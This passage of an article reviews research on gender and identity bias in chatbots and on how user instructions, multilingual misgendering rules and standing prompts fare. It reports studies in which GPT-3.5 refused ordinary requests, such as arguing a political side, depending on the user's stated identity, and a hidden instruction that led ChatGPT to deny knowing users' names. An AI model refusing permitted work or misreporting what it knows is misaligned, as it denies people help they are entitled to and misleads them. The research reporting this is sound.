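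This theory is also difficult to use as an instruction. A standpoint theory has to explain how someone gains access to the privileged view, and whether being in the right social position is necessary or enough. According to the philosopher Catharine MacKinnon, women gain that access by coming to a shared understanding of their situation and acting on it together. A chatbot told to take up the standpoint of a subjugated gender has done neither. It can draw on what people of that gender have written, which may be valuable, but it can also draw on what others have written about them, so a prompt like "Act as a woman" could bring out stereotypes as easily as insight.

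The norms about openness are probably more useful to an individual user. Someone who saves the instruction "Say whose perspective your answer reflects" can at least see whether the chatbot follows it. The chatbot's statement may be wrong, but the user can dispute it, as the researchers wanted.

### What the extra length costs

The extra steps take time and computing power. Suppose a user asks for a 400-word story. With a role prefix, the model reads about 30 words and writes 400. With implication prompting, it reads about 950 words and writes about 850, because it writes the story, then a short explanation, then the story again. For gender stereotypes, self-refinement worked as well with one fewer step.

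Self-written rules should take less computation for long replies, because the model writes the story only once. For a two-line answer, the list of harms and rules could be longer than the answer.

A long text in the system prompt adds to the cost of every message the user sends. Haraway's essay is 25 pages long, and in the Berlin experiment every question was a separate request that included the conversation so far. A sorting test with forty words would therefore have sent the essay to the model about forty times. Services can reduce the cost of repeated text by storing it, but the model still has to take it into account.

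Guiding a model through reasoning steps seems to help more than giving it a longer explanation. *The power of Prompts* (2024) tested this in machine translation, where choosing the right gender often depends on identifying whom a pronoun refers to. Describing the problem of gender bias did not help, and neither did examples on their own. The translations improved only when the prompt led the model through the reasoning step by step. Even then, Llama-2-7B-chat did better with a schematic outline than with a detailed one.

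The effect on quality depended on the model and the task. Furniturewala and colleagues also tested their models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to check whether models repeat common falsehoods. The short prefixes lowered accuracy by an average of 15 per cent, and with the instruction, Mistral's accuracy fell from 41 to 24 per cent. Implication prompting raised average accuracy by 9 per cent.

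On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, implication prompting cut MPT-Instruct's accuracy from 58.5 per cent to between 44 and 47. The researchers call the overall results competitive, but a user of that model would have noticed the drop. Llama-2 got only 35 per cent right with no prompt, which is worse than random guessing, so the test may partly have measured whether the models gave a usable answer.

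*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) found a clearer drawback with newer models. On BBQ, prompts against bias helped with the ambiguous questions but sharply reduced accuracy on the clear ones. With one such method, Llama 3.1 answered 88 per cent of the ambiguous questions correctly but only 73 per cent of the clear ones.

That trade-off could be a bad one for someone who uses a chatbot to write emails. If they have already said that the surgeon is a woman, they need the chatbot to remember it, and a prompt that makes it more cautious about gender may make it less likely to do so.

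## Rules against misgendering in 42 languages and dialects

A user who writes in English can tell a chatbot to call a surgeon "they" until someone mentions the surgeon's gender, but that instruction has no obvious translation in many other languages. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues, 2025) presents rules against misgendering for 42 languages and dialects and tests them on meeting summaries. The researchers, who work mainly at Microsoft, asked native speakers to comment on the rules, a step that the English experiments on stereotypes did not include.

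### Why "they" does not translate

English shows a person's gender mostly in pronouns, and readers already know the neutral pronoun "they". For example, "The vet said they would be late" works for a vet of any gender.

In German, the article, the noun and the pronoun all have to agree. A male vet is "der Tierarzt" and takes "er" (he), while a female vet is "die Tierärztin" and takes "sie" (she). A writer who doesn't know the vet's gender therefore has trouble with the article and noun as well as the pronoun. Translating "they" doesn't help, because the German word for "they" is also "sie". *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) describes newer neutral forms such as "dier Tierarzt\*in" with the pronoun "xier", but German speakers have not agreed on any one set.

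Rules against misgendering face different problems in other languages. In Spanish, a group of ten women and one man takes masculine forms. A Russian speaker in the Microsoft study found plural pronouns for one person very unnatural. Turkish has no grammatical gender, so there is much less for a rule to correct.

Even in English, "they" can be the wrong pronoun. Sitaram and colleagues also count it as misgendering when a model uses neutral language for someone whose gendered pronouns it has been given. A good rule has to stop the model from guessing a person's gender while still letting it use the pronouns it has been given.

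### How speakers changed the drafts

The researchers took their drafts from Microsoft's style guides for inclusive writing. They then asked ten native speakers of each language to rate their agreement with the guide from 1 to 5, keeping in mind everyone who might use the application, and to comment on how their language handles gender neutrality. The average score was 4.2.

| Language | Agreement | What speakers said |
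|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 4.8 | Neutral wording is simple |
| English | 4.7 | The subject is highly politicised in the US |
| Spanish | 4.7 | Neutral forms can produce malformed sentences |
| Russian | 4.5 | Neutral forms might even cause offence |
| Greek | 4.2 | Writers increasingly prefer general terms to masculine ones |
| Arabic | 4.2 | A sentence can be politically correct but ungrammatical, or the reverse |
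| Croatian | 3.9 | Somebody will be angry whatever the rule is |
| German (Switzerland) | 3.8 | Speakers disagree about the asterisk |
| German (Germany) | 3.7 | Speakers disagree about the asterisk |
| Hebrew | 3.4 | Dots and dashes inside words interrupt reading |

One Croatian speaker compared the project to "trying to install a jet engine onto a Harley-Davidson". Official language bodies for Spanish, German and Quebec French discourage some of the new gender-neutral forms.

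These scores are for the drafts, and the researchers do not report ratings for the revised rules. The raters were also an unusual group, since about three quarters had training in linguistics and only 2 per cent identified as non-binary. That is about eight of the roughly 420 raters, so most languages had no non-binary rater, which is a serious gap in a project about misgendering.

### The German asterisk

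In German, raters disagreed mainly over an asterisk that writers put between a noun and its feminine ending, as in "Kolleg\*innen" (colleagues), to include people of every gender. Some wanted it, while others objected that the main regulatory body for German had not accepted it.

The revised rule tells the model to look for a neutral noun first and to use the asterisk sparingly: "only use it when the user has employed '\*' before". This is how it could change the start of a sentence about a computer user "with the appropriate rights":

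| Situation | Wording |
|---|---|
| No rule | "Ein Benutzer mit entsprechenden Rechten kann …" (masculine) |
| The user has never typed an asterisk | "Personen mit entsprechenden Rechten können …" (people) |
| The user writes with asterisks, and no neutral noun fits | "Benutzer\*innen mit entsprechenden Rechten können …" (users of any gender) |

The first and last versions come from Sitaram and colleagues, and the middle one is an invented example that follows their advice to use general nouns.

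The compromise bases the limit on the user's own writing, so they don't have to find a setting. But this is an inferred limit, and the inference can be wrong. A model that followed the rule literally could mistake asterisks in a colleague's pasted text, or one typed as a bullet point, for the user's permission.

The German rule ends with a separate instruction for real people, to "use the pronouns they prefer", which the model can follow only if it has information about which pronouns those are.

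### The test on meeting summaries

The researchers invented 20 meetings. In one, a man, a woman and someone whose gender is not identifiable discuss the launch of a soap brand. GPT-4o wrote a transcript of each meeting in each language, then checked that it matched the description. If it didn't, GPT-4o tried again using the comments from its check. Native speakers then corrected the transcripts.

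GPT-4o summarised every transcript twice, once with a basic prompt and once with the rules for its language added. For 27 of the languages, three native speakers rated the summaries. They recorded an assumption if a summary gave a gender to someone whose gender the transcript didn't specify, and a mistake if it contradicted a gender the transcript did specify. They also rated quality from 0 to 2, ignoring any problems with gender.

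| Human ratings | Basic prompt | With the rules | Languages that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an assumption | 70% | 24% | 96% |
| Summaries with a mistake | 26% | 14% | 54% |
| Average quality | 1.7 | 1.8 | 65% |

Assumptions about gender fell sharply almost everywhere. However, the basic prompt contained no instruction about misgendering, so the comparison does not show whether the full rules worked better than one short sentence such as "Don't guess anyone's gender" would have.

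The results for mistakes varied much more across languages. Mistakes fell considerably in Arabic, Czech, Welsh and Korean, but rose a little in Spanish, Hungarian, Dutch and Ukrainian, and sharply in Russian. With 20 summaries per language, a single summary changes the rate by five percentage points, so the small rises could be due to chance, though the rise in Russian is harder to explain that way. Sitaram and colleagues write in their abstract that the rules reduced misgendering "across all languages", which is nearly true of assumptions but not of mistakes.

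Speakers' approval of a draft did not reliably predict whether the rule would work. Russian speakers had rated theirs 4.5, well above the average. The rise may have occurred because a rule full of advice about neutral wording makes the model less accurate when a person's gender is known, though the Microsoft researchers did not test this explanation. Prompts against bias had a similar drawback in English, where they helped with ambiguous questions but reduced accuracy on clear ones.

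Average quality did not suffer, although it dropped slightly in a few languages, including Korean, Swedish and Lithuanian.

The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the summaries, and compared its ratings with the majority view of the human raters using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here, *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because mistakes are rare. If 14 per cent of summaries contain a mistake, a judge that always answers "no mistake" agrees with people 86 per cent of the time, but its kappa is 0.

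GPT-4o's kappa was 0.42 for assumptions, 0.14 for mistakes and 0.03 for quality, while average agreement among the human raters was 0.75. GPT-4o also reported fewer mistakes in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, the four languages that Sitaram and colleagues highlight as ones where people had found more. A developer who relied on GPT-4o's ratings would have released the Russian rule as an improvement.

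The study used only one model for the summaries, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so newer models may need the rules less or follow them better.

### A shared rule or a personal preference

Speakers helped to shape these rules, but users did not set them. The researchers decided which comments to act on, then put the same rule in the prompt for every summary in a given language. A German speaker who dislikes the result had no say in it unless they were one of the ten raters.

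A shared rule still protects people whom personal instructions miss, because the person a summary misgenders is often not the person who asked for it. Suppose Sam, who uses "they", attends a meeting and the manager's chatbot writes the minutes. An instruction in Sam's own account has no effect on that chatbot, but a shared rule can at least stop it from guessing Sam's gender. A shared rule also protects people who would rather not explain their gender to a chatbot.

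On the other hand, speakers of the same language disagree on some of the questions a shared rule has to settle. Averaging their ratings doesn't resolve the disagreement, since an average of 3.7 can mean that ten people mildly agree or that half are enthusiastic and half are not. Letting each user choose doesn't resolve it either if a whole team reads the minutes, because the manager's choice about asterisks then applies to everyone.

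A shared default is a good way to settle whether a chatbot guesses an unknown person's gender, because guessing can hurt someone who has no control over the chatbot. The user can decide whether to write "Benutzer\*innen" or "Personen", since that is mostly a matter of style. A named person's pronouns are up to that person, whatever the user or the developer prefers. For Sam's meeting, the developer could add a place where participants state their pronouns and pass them to the model with the transcript.

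Sitaram and colleagues have released their rules for anyone to use, so users could also copy those for their language into a saved instruction. The researchers recommend testing the rules before using them in a new application, and advise against combining rules for different languages in one prompt.

### Whether models keep to a stated pronoun

*Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models use the pronouns a prompt gives for a person. Each prompt declares the pronouns and then leaves a blank to fill. One prompt, for example, gives Aamari's pronouns as "xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself" and asks the model to complete a sentence about Aamari. The table shows average accuracy with the declaration alone and with solved examples added.

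| Model | Declaration only (%) | With examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96.9 | 97.2 |
| GPT-4o | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.1 | 92.5 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 66.9 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.8 | 88.5 |

The best models have improved greatly since the 2023 study that introduced this test, in which models averaged 31 per cent on "they" and under 8 per cent on neopronouns. Claude 4 Sonnet got "xe" right every time and did slightly worse on "he". DeepSeek-V3 scored only 21 per cent on "he" without examples, which suggests that it had trouble with the format of the question as well as with unusual pronouns.

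Models can still infer a person's gender from their name when the pronoun suggests otherwise. In another test, Tang and colleagues gave models a sentence with a name and a pronoun and asked them to work out the person's gender from the pronoun. When someone with a typically female name was "he", Claude answered "male" only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-4o. The test assumes that pronouns directly indicate gender, which isn't true for everyone, but users whose names and pronouns don't match in the expected way have some reason for concern.

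Each of these prompts mentions only one person, but real emails and minutes usually mention several. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which adding one sentence about another person lowered models' accuracy by 34 per cent. People make almost no errors on the same task.

Trinley and colleagues investigated why. In one of their examples, a technician is "they", a customer is "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. Three influences pull in different directions:

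- The link between the technician and the stated pronoun favours "they".
- The most recent pronoun in the text is "she".
- The stereotype of a technician favours "he".

To test whether these influences operate inside a model, the researchers ran it on one text, copied part of its internal state into a run on another text, and checked whether the chosen pronoun changed. They found all three influences in the models they examined this way, and none was dominant in every model. A combination of the three accounted for at least 91 per cent of the models' choices. So even when a text states someone's pronoun, the stereotype and the most recent pronoun can still affect which one the model chooses.

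Training a model to reason step by step helps it somewhat with pronouns. In *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, Gautam (2026) compared six open models before and after training on worked reasoning, mostly about mathematics, code and logic. Accuracy rose by a relative 31 per cent across six tests of pronoun use and understanding. Part of this gain came from learning to follow instructions, because five of the six original models had not been trained to do so. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, got worse at two tests of stated pronouns that involved only one person. On the harder tests with two people, most models did only slightly better than chance even after training.

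German's extra gender markings make neutral writing difficult, but they also help a model keep to a gender it has been given. Mewes and colleagues tested seven models on German texts and found near-perfect agreement for "er" and "sie" when the text mentioned only one person. Unlike in English, the models did about equally well with masculine and feminine pronouns, and occupational stereotypes had only a weak effect.

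The models almost never produced a neutral pronoun such as "xier" from the noun alone, but they could reuse one that appeared in the text. When the researchers added up to five sentences about a second person, accuracy fell for every set of pronouns. Averaged over texts with and without a second person, accuracy was about 67 per cent for "er" and "xier", 63 per cent for "sie" and 23 per cent for "en", another neutral pronoun. In most errors, the models repeated the other person's pronoun.

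These experiments measured which pronoun a model assigned the highest probability or had it fill in a blank, and none used a model newer than mid-2025. Mewes and colleagues also left out reasoning models and chatbots with extensive further training, and they caution that results may differ for freely written text. The stated pronoun was also in the text, usually a few sentences before the blank, rather than in a saved instruction. To check whether a chatbot uses a stated pronoun correctly, a user would do better to use a message that mentions at least one other person, because a message about only one person is easier to get right.

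## What users ask for, and what changes when a chatbot knows who they are

Researchers or developers wrote nearly all the instructions in the experiments described so far. People who write their own mostly want a more useful chatbot, and fewer set limits on it.

In *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 169 people in the US and the UK who had customised a chatbot in a lasting way, for example with custom instructions or a custom GPT. Such people seem to be a minority even among chatbot users. Of the 1,071 people who started the survey, only 213 clearly said they had customised a chatbot this way. The researchers excluded 44 of these, including 28 who appeared to have used AI to write their answers.

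The remaining participants explained in their own words why they had customised the chatbot. Most gave several reasons, which the researchers sorted into seven motives.

| Motive | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| More useful help with less effort | 83% |
| Emotional support or companionship | 40% |
| Trust and reliability | 24% |
| More pushback | 19% |
| A more humanlike or more tool-like chatbot | 14% |
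| Creativity or playfulness | 14% |
| An extension of oneself | 10% |

None of these motives is mainly about stereotypes, although some people who wanted reliability also mentioned bias. Nineteen per cent wanted pushback, but the share of all users who would ask a chatbot to disagree with them is probably lower, since most people never customise anything. Asking doesn't always work, either. One participant who had told the chatbot to stop agreeing with everything found it "quite resistant to my instructions".

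About 70 per cent of participants changed their instructions after trying them out, and 41 per cent involved the chatbot in the process, for instance by having it review a draft. An experiment that tests one fixed sentence is therefore testing an instruction that many users would have revised.

Other people struggle to write a usable instruction. For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked 1,200 people in the US in April and May 2025 to tell a chatbot which kinds of question it should personalise. The most common theme, from 22 per cent, was to exclude work, while 9 per cent wanted personalisation only for work. An earlier version of the paper, *Personalization in Practice*, also reports that 18 per cent mentioned food and only 14 people mentioned demographic characteristics.

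Many of the instructions were too vague to follow. For example, "Personalize where a unique response is required" leaves the chatbot to work out which questions require one. The participants wrote these instructions for a survey, so someone with a specific complaint might write clearer ones.

### What people want done about gender bias

*Wanted* (Di Bonaventura, Nwachukwu and Stoica, 2025) reports written answers from eighteen women and one man at a workshop on gender bias in June 2024. All nineteen thought that the most important way to reduce gender bias in a language model was to choose its training data carefully, which users of a finished chatbot cannot do.

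Di Bonaventura and colleagues found that the participants also largely agreed on how to measure bias, but differed widely on how a system should warn them about it. The form suggested warning them with a benchmark score, a count of safety tests passed, or examples of biased output. The disagreement is more informative than the agreement, because the participants had just heard the researchers' presentation on reducing and measuring bias. The sample was small, and most participants rated themselves as novices or advanced beginners with language models.

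The researchers propose software that measures bias while a model runs and lets each person choose how to see the result. A warning wouldn't change the output, but users could learn from it whether their instruction was working.

Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewed a more varied group of 25 people, of whom nine were non-binary or transgender, eight were women and eight were men. They also had ChatGPT write 160 short narratives about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or "a person", on subjects such as buying a car or applying for jobs.

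The men in these narratives worried about unemployment, and some were providers for their families. The women dealt with money problems and rejection. The non-binary characters' difficulties were mostly about being non-binary, and ChatGPT could describe even a car as "a reflection of their fluid identity". When the prompt said only "a person" and ChatGPT did not give the character a gender, the narrative was noticeably more generic.

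Non-binary and transgender interviewees found some of ChatGPT's output condescending and stereotyped. Women pointed to emotional and traditional portrayals, and men noticed a lack of diversity but had fewer concerns. Participants suggested that ChatGPT write about every gender in equal depth and ask clarifying questions. A user could put both requests in a saved instruction.

### Correcting a companion chatbot

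Users of companion chatbots often object to a biased remark after it appears. *User-Driven Value Alignment* draws on 77 complaints from seven social media platforms and interviews with 20 experienced users who had posted such complaints. Misogyny came up in 48 of the complaints and bias against LGBTQ+ people in 30. Others described racism, contempt for poor people, and insults about disability or appearance.

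The interviewees had tried seven kinds of correction, and most had tried more than one.

| What users tried | Interviewees | How well they thought it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting, regenerating or rewriting replies | 11 | The remarks often came back |
| Reasoning with the chatbot | 11 | Could last, but took patience |
| Giving low ratings | 9 | One rating did little, but several might help |
| Changing the character's description | 8 | Fewer remarks, but earlier conversations still had an effect |
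| Expressing anger | 7 | Sometimes worked, but could be exhausting |
| Speaking gently | 6 | Could last, but took patience |
| Stepping outside the role-play | At least 4 | A quick apology, but the bias remained |

Changing the character's description comes closest to a saved limit. One person who added lines about respecting women and being polite saw fewer discriminatory remarks.

The way context works may explain part of this pattern. Deleting a remark removes it from the text the model reads, but adds nothing to prevent the next one. An objection stays in the conversation, so the model can keep reading it as long as the software includes it in that text. This would also explain why one interviewee's chatbot became gentler over many conversations, yet the interviewee found that the same character still made discriminatory remarks to a new account.

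These are users' own impressions, with no controlled comparison. One interviewee argued with a chatbot for several hours without changing its attitude, and ended up mentally and physically exhausted. Deletion could be painful too, because it erased conversations that people valued.

Some users put up with bias when it seemed to fit the character. One user was unsure whether to teach gender equality to a companion from Chinese history. A limit on sexism would have spoiled that role-play for some people and made it bearable for others.

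### Stereotyped answers or generic ones

Users who want a chatbot to treat them fairly may want it to consider their identity or to ignore it. In a two-part study of this choice, Wang and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people, split evenly among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each person said, for each of 20 everyday questions, whether the chatbot should personalise its answer using what it already knew or had inferred about them.

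Whether participants wanted a personalised answer depended heavily on the question. Two thirds wanted one about what to make for dinner, but only 21 per cent wanted one about a piece of Python code. Black participants wanted the chatbot to consider their race for 16.7 per cent of questions, compared with 11.1 per cent for white participants. Women wanted it to consider their gender for 23.0 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for men.

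The groups that wanted more of this personalisation also worried more about its effects. The table shows average worry on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Group | Worry about generic answers | Worry about stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| White participants | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Women | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Men | 5.3 | 3.6 |

Wang and colleagues call this a "personalization double bind", drawing on the philosopher Sukaina Hirji's work on choices where every option contributes to the chooser's oppression. A Black woman who lets a chatbot consider her identity risks a stereotyped answer. If she doesn't, she may get an answer written for a default user who is young, educated, white and male.

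For the second part, 800 people pasted the same 13 questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts with personalisation switched on, and sent the researchers the answers. The ChatGPT answers came from GPT-4o mini. This method is much closer to ordinary use than an experiment with invented users.

Seven of the questions asked for five recommendations, such as films, haircuts or cuisines. The researchers measured personalisation as

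$$1 - \frac{s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4+s_5}{5}$$

where *s*₁ to *s*₅ are the shares of users who received each of the five most common recommendations. If each of the top five films went to 60 per cent of users, the score would be 40 per cent. By this measure, the chatbots generally personalised more than people wanted, except on cuisines and dating apps.

That conclusion is shaky, because a chatbot that picks films partly at random also gives different people different lists. The measure counts this variation as personalisation even if the chatbot knows nothing about the users.

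The comparison between groups is sounder. The researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and checked whether the actual difference between groups, such as men and women, was larger than the differences shuffling produced. Most differences in recommendations by race or gender were not statistically significant, but both chatbots clearly suggested different haircuts to men and women. Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods, and preliminary evidence indicated that the cards it suggested to men had slightly higher annual fees.

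Generic answers were much more common. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people, Ethiopian food to four and Vietnamese food to one. When it appeared to use someone's identity, it could be badly wrong. It recommended Grindr, a dating app mainly for queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men.

On this evidence, both worries were reasonable, but generic answers were the more common problem in 2025. A user could address the cuisine problem without mentioning race by saving the instruction "Include West African dishes when I ask for dinner ideas", but would need a similar rule for every subject where the default answer didn't suit them.

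### Finding out what the chatbot knows

Users also have difficulty finding out what they have disclosed. Wang and colleagues found that 68 per cent of the ChatGPT users they asked did not know about its saved memories, including 55 per cent of those who had saved memories. After reviewing their memories, 91 per cent said they would keep using the feature. By the end of the study, after seeing the personalised answers, only 26 per cent still wanted to.

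Asking a chatbot whether it knows who you are isn't a reliable check. Among users who had typed their name into ChatGPT's custom instructions, 39 per cent were told that it didn't know their name. The hidden text around those instructions may have contributed. A version that OpenAI published in October 2024 included the words "don't acknowledge the existence of these instructions", which applied unless the request was directly related to the profile.

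### Refusals that depend on the user

Some personal rules disclose the user's identity even though the user only wants to set a limit. For example, "I'm a trans woman, so don't call me 'sir'" also tells the model that the user is trans, and the model may use that fact in other responses.

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, the 2024 study in which ChatGPT resisted arguing for positions its user would dislike, measured how much such facts mattered to GPT-3.5. The researchers put a short biography of the invented user before the request, sent more than 225,000 requests in total and had GPT-4o label the refusals. These were the rates for political requests:

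| Request | Refused for conservative users | Refused for liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| For a conservative position | 44% | 76% |
| For a liberal position | 68% | 40% |

Someone preparing for a debate would have found it harder to get the other side's arguments after mentioning their own politics. These rates don't apply to requests in general, because the researchers kept only requests that the model refused for some users and not others.

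The chatbot refused requests for dangerous or illegal information more often for women than for men, for younger users than for older ones, and for Asian-Americans than for other ethnic groups. This evidence is weaker because ChatGPT wrote the biographies, five for each group, and the women's often mentioned gender explicitly while the men's did not. Refusals of these requests also differed significantly between two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, so the gap between women and men could partly reflect the particular biographies.

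### Names and stereotypes

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested how a user's first name affects the replies of six OpenAI models. They took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a typically female or typically male name. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether the difference between two replies matched a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor.

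Replies also vary by chance, so John might get the nursing advice instead. The researchers therefore subtracted the share of pairs that reversed a stereotype from the share that matched one. If 6 of 100 pairs matched a stereotype and 5 reversed one (invented figures), the score would be 1 per cent.

Across random English conversations, the score was below 0.1 per cent for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above 2 per cent. The newer models scored below 1 per cent on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of replies. People's ratings of gender stereotypes agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

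Harmful stereotypes were roughly twice as common when ChatGPT got the user's name from memory as when it got the name from custom instructions. Hidden text described custom instructions as mostly irrelevant, which may have reduced the name's influence.

These results are reassuring about names, but they are two years old and come from the company that makes the models. Eloundou and colleagues also point out that people in different groups may write differently and ask about different things, which their method cannot detect because it changes only the name.

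### Writing style

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested writing style directly. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other was more direct and used "I". For 57 of 60 sampled rewrites, at least two of three human raters judged that the request was still for the same task.

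The researchers sent both versions to GPT-4 and three smaller open models. In emails and job applications, the style associated with women generally led to simpler, more readable text. In all three kinds of document, it also led to text that was less formal but no less polite. The request's complexity explained at most 34 per cent of the variation in the reply's complexity, so the models were not simply copying the user's level of language.

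The researchers then added "Sign off as", followed by a common male or female name, to each request. The name had almost no effect, and the effect of writing style remained about as large as before.

They also looked inside a small Llama model for an explanation. A simple classifier that read the model's internal signals identified a request's writing style with 99 per cent accuracy, but the gender of the sign-off name with only 72 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

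The experiment has some weaknesses. The rewrites concentrated features that are uncommon in real requests, fewer than 1 per cent of which contained tag questions such as "isn't it?". Some rewrites also changed more than tone. "Let's compose an email together" asks the model to collaborate, and in the researchers' example the reply began with an offer of help instead of the email. A simpler email isn't necessarily worse, although a letter that sounded less professional might hurt a job applicant.

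### Why an instruction may miss writing style

A user can ask a chatbot to ignore their name, because the name is one identifiable word. "Ignore my gender" is less likely to stop writing style from affecting the answers, because the model may be responding to phrases like "maybe we could" without inferring the user's gender. Van Koevering and Field note that their results apply to anyone who writes this way, including men.

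The user's style also reappears in every message, and a saved instruction adds text to the context without removing the user's phrasing. Users could learn to write more bluntly, but the researchers argue that it is unfair to expect this and that people mostly use such phrases without thinking. A user who sees only one reply also can't tell that a blunter request would have produced a different one.

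An instruction about the result, such as "Write my job applications in a formal style, however casually I ask", has a better chance of working. The user can check whether the letter is formal without knowing why earlier ones weren't. Van Koevering and Field suggest that users could add a system prompt or have a model rephrase their requests, but they did not test a system prompt. They also object that either method uses extra tokens, a burden that falls on people who write in a style associated with women.

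### Large effects in tests, small ones in real accounts

The studies seem to disagree about how much a user's identity matters, but they measured different things.

| Study | What the model received | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* | An invented biography | Refusals, especially of political requests |
| Eloundou and colleagues | A stored first name | Few harmful stereotypes, mostly in open-ended tasks |
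| Van Koevering and Field | A sign-off name | Virtually nothing |
| Van Koevering and Field | A different writing style | Complexity and formality |
| Wang and colleagues | Real users' accounts | Little by race or gender, apart from haircuts and a few other topics |

Wang and colleagues tested the contrast by adding sentences such as "Keep in mind that I am Black" to their own questions. GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to every user described as Black and to 6 per cent of those described as white. It recommended *Little Women* to all the users described as women and none of those described as men. In the real accounts, ChatGPT recommended *Black Panther* to one of 400 people, although half of them were Black.

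The researchers conclude that tests with invented users can greatly exaggerate what happens in practice. A likely reason is that someone who mentions their race when asking for a film recommendation seems to want the model to use it, while a fact stored in an account's memory doesn't suggest that.

But their field study doesn't contradict the findings on writing style. Every participant pasted in the same questions, which removed any differences in how they would have phrased them. The study also compared only lists of recommendations, which would look the same whether the explanation around them was formal or casual. ChatGPT now builds much fuller profiles of its users than it did in spring 2025, so identity could have more influence today.

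A personal rule that mentions an identity is partly like the test sentences and partly like the real accounts. The user states the identity deliberately, as in the tests, but saves it separately from any particular question. None of these studies tested a saved rule that discloses an identity and forbids stereotypes about it, so its effect could be closer to either result.

Users can avoid the problem by leaving out personal details when a rule works without them. "Don't guess anyone's gender" works the same way whoever writes it, and "Give me the strongest case for both sides" doesn't require the user to mention a political party. Other rules inevitably reveal something about the user. A chatbot can't use someone's correct pronouns without knowing them, and a rule about kosher recipes suggests the user's religion even if it never names it.

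## Why chatbots stop following a standing instruction

A standing instruction can fail even when nobody is trying to get round it. Suppose a chatbot obeys a saved rule in 98 per cent of its replies, and whether it obeys in one reply has no bearing on the next. The chance that fifty replies all obey is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

so almost two thirds of users would see the rule broken at least once in fifty replies. For a 95 per cent chance of fifty clean replies, the chatbot would have to obey about 999 times in 1,000. With three rules that each hold 98 per cent of the time, the chance that all three survive fifty replies is only about 5 per cent.

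Replies in the same conversation aren't independent, because the model reads its earlier replies as part of the context, and a reply that breaks the rule can act as an example for the next. In an extreme case, the model would break the rule in every reply in 2 per cent of conversations and never in the rest. Average compliance would still be 98 per cent, but most users would think the rule worked perfectly and a few would think it did nothing.

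The success rate also changes with the length of the conversation, the number of rules, their wording and the model's training.

### Long conversations

Instruction drift is the gradual weakening of an instruction as a conversation goes on. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. For example, the prompt for the tested copy might be "Always reply in French", while its partner was told to be joyful. In each of eight rounds, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as what a tourist should do in London, and a short program checked whether the answer was in French.

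Over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues suspect that attention decay is the cause. Attention is how a language model weights each earlier token when it computes the next one. The weights add up to 1, so any weight given to new tokens leaves less for the instruction. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 20-token instruction would get 10 per cent of it in a context of 200 tokens and 0.2 per cent in a context of 10,000. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) explains drift this way, as a geometric consequence of a growing context.

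In the part of a small LLaMA model that Li and colleagues plotted in their 2024 study, the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost level while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. This doesn't fit an even spread of attention, and it suggests that text from the other speaker weakens an instruction more than length alone does. Attention does seem to matter, though. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* reports that models followed an instruction better when attention to it was artificially increased, but they also began to echo its wording in their replies.

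*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that training may also contribute. It rewards replies that are agreeable and fit the conversation, so a model may adapt to the chat instead of following the original instruction.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to a limit that a user might set. In its benchmark, PrefEval, a user states a preference such as "I don't like jazz", talks about other things, and then asks a question whose usual answer would conflict with it, such as what to do in New Orleans. After ten turns, most models followed the preference less than 10 per cent of the time. The table shows results for questions about where to eat while travelling, with and without a reminder to consider the user's preferences.

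| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

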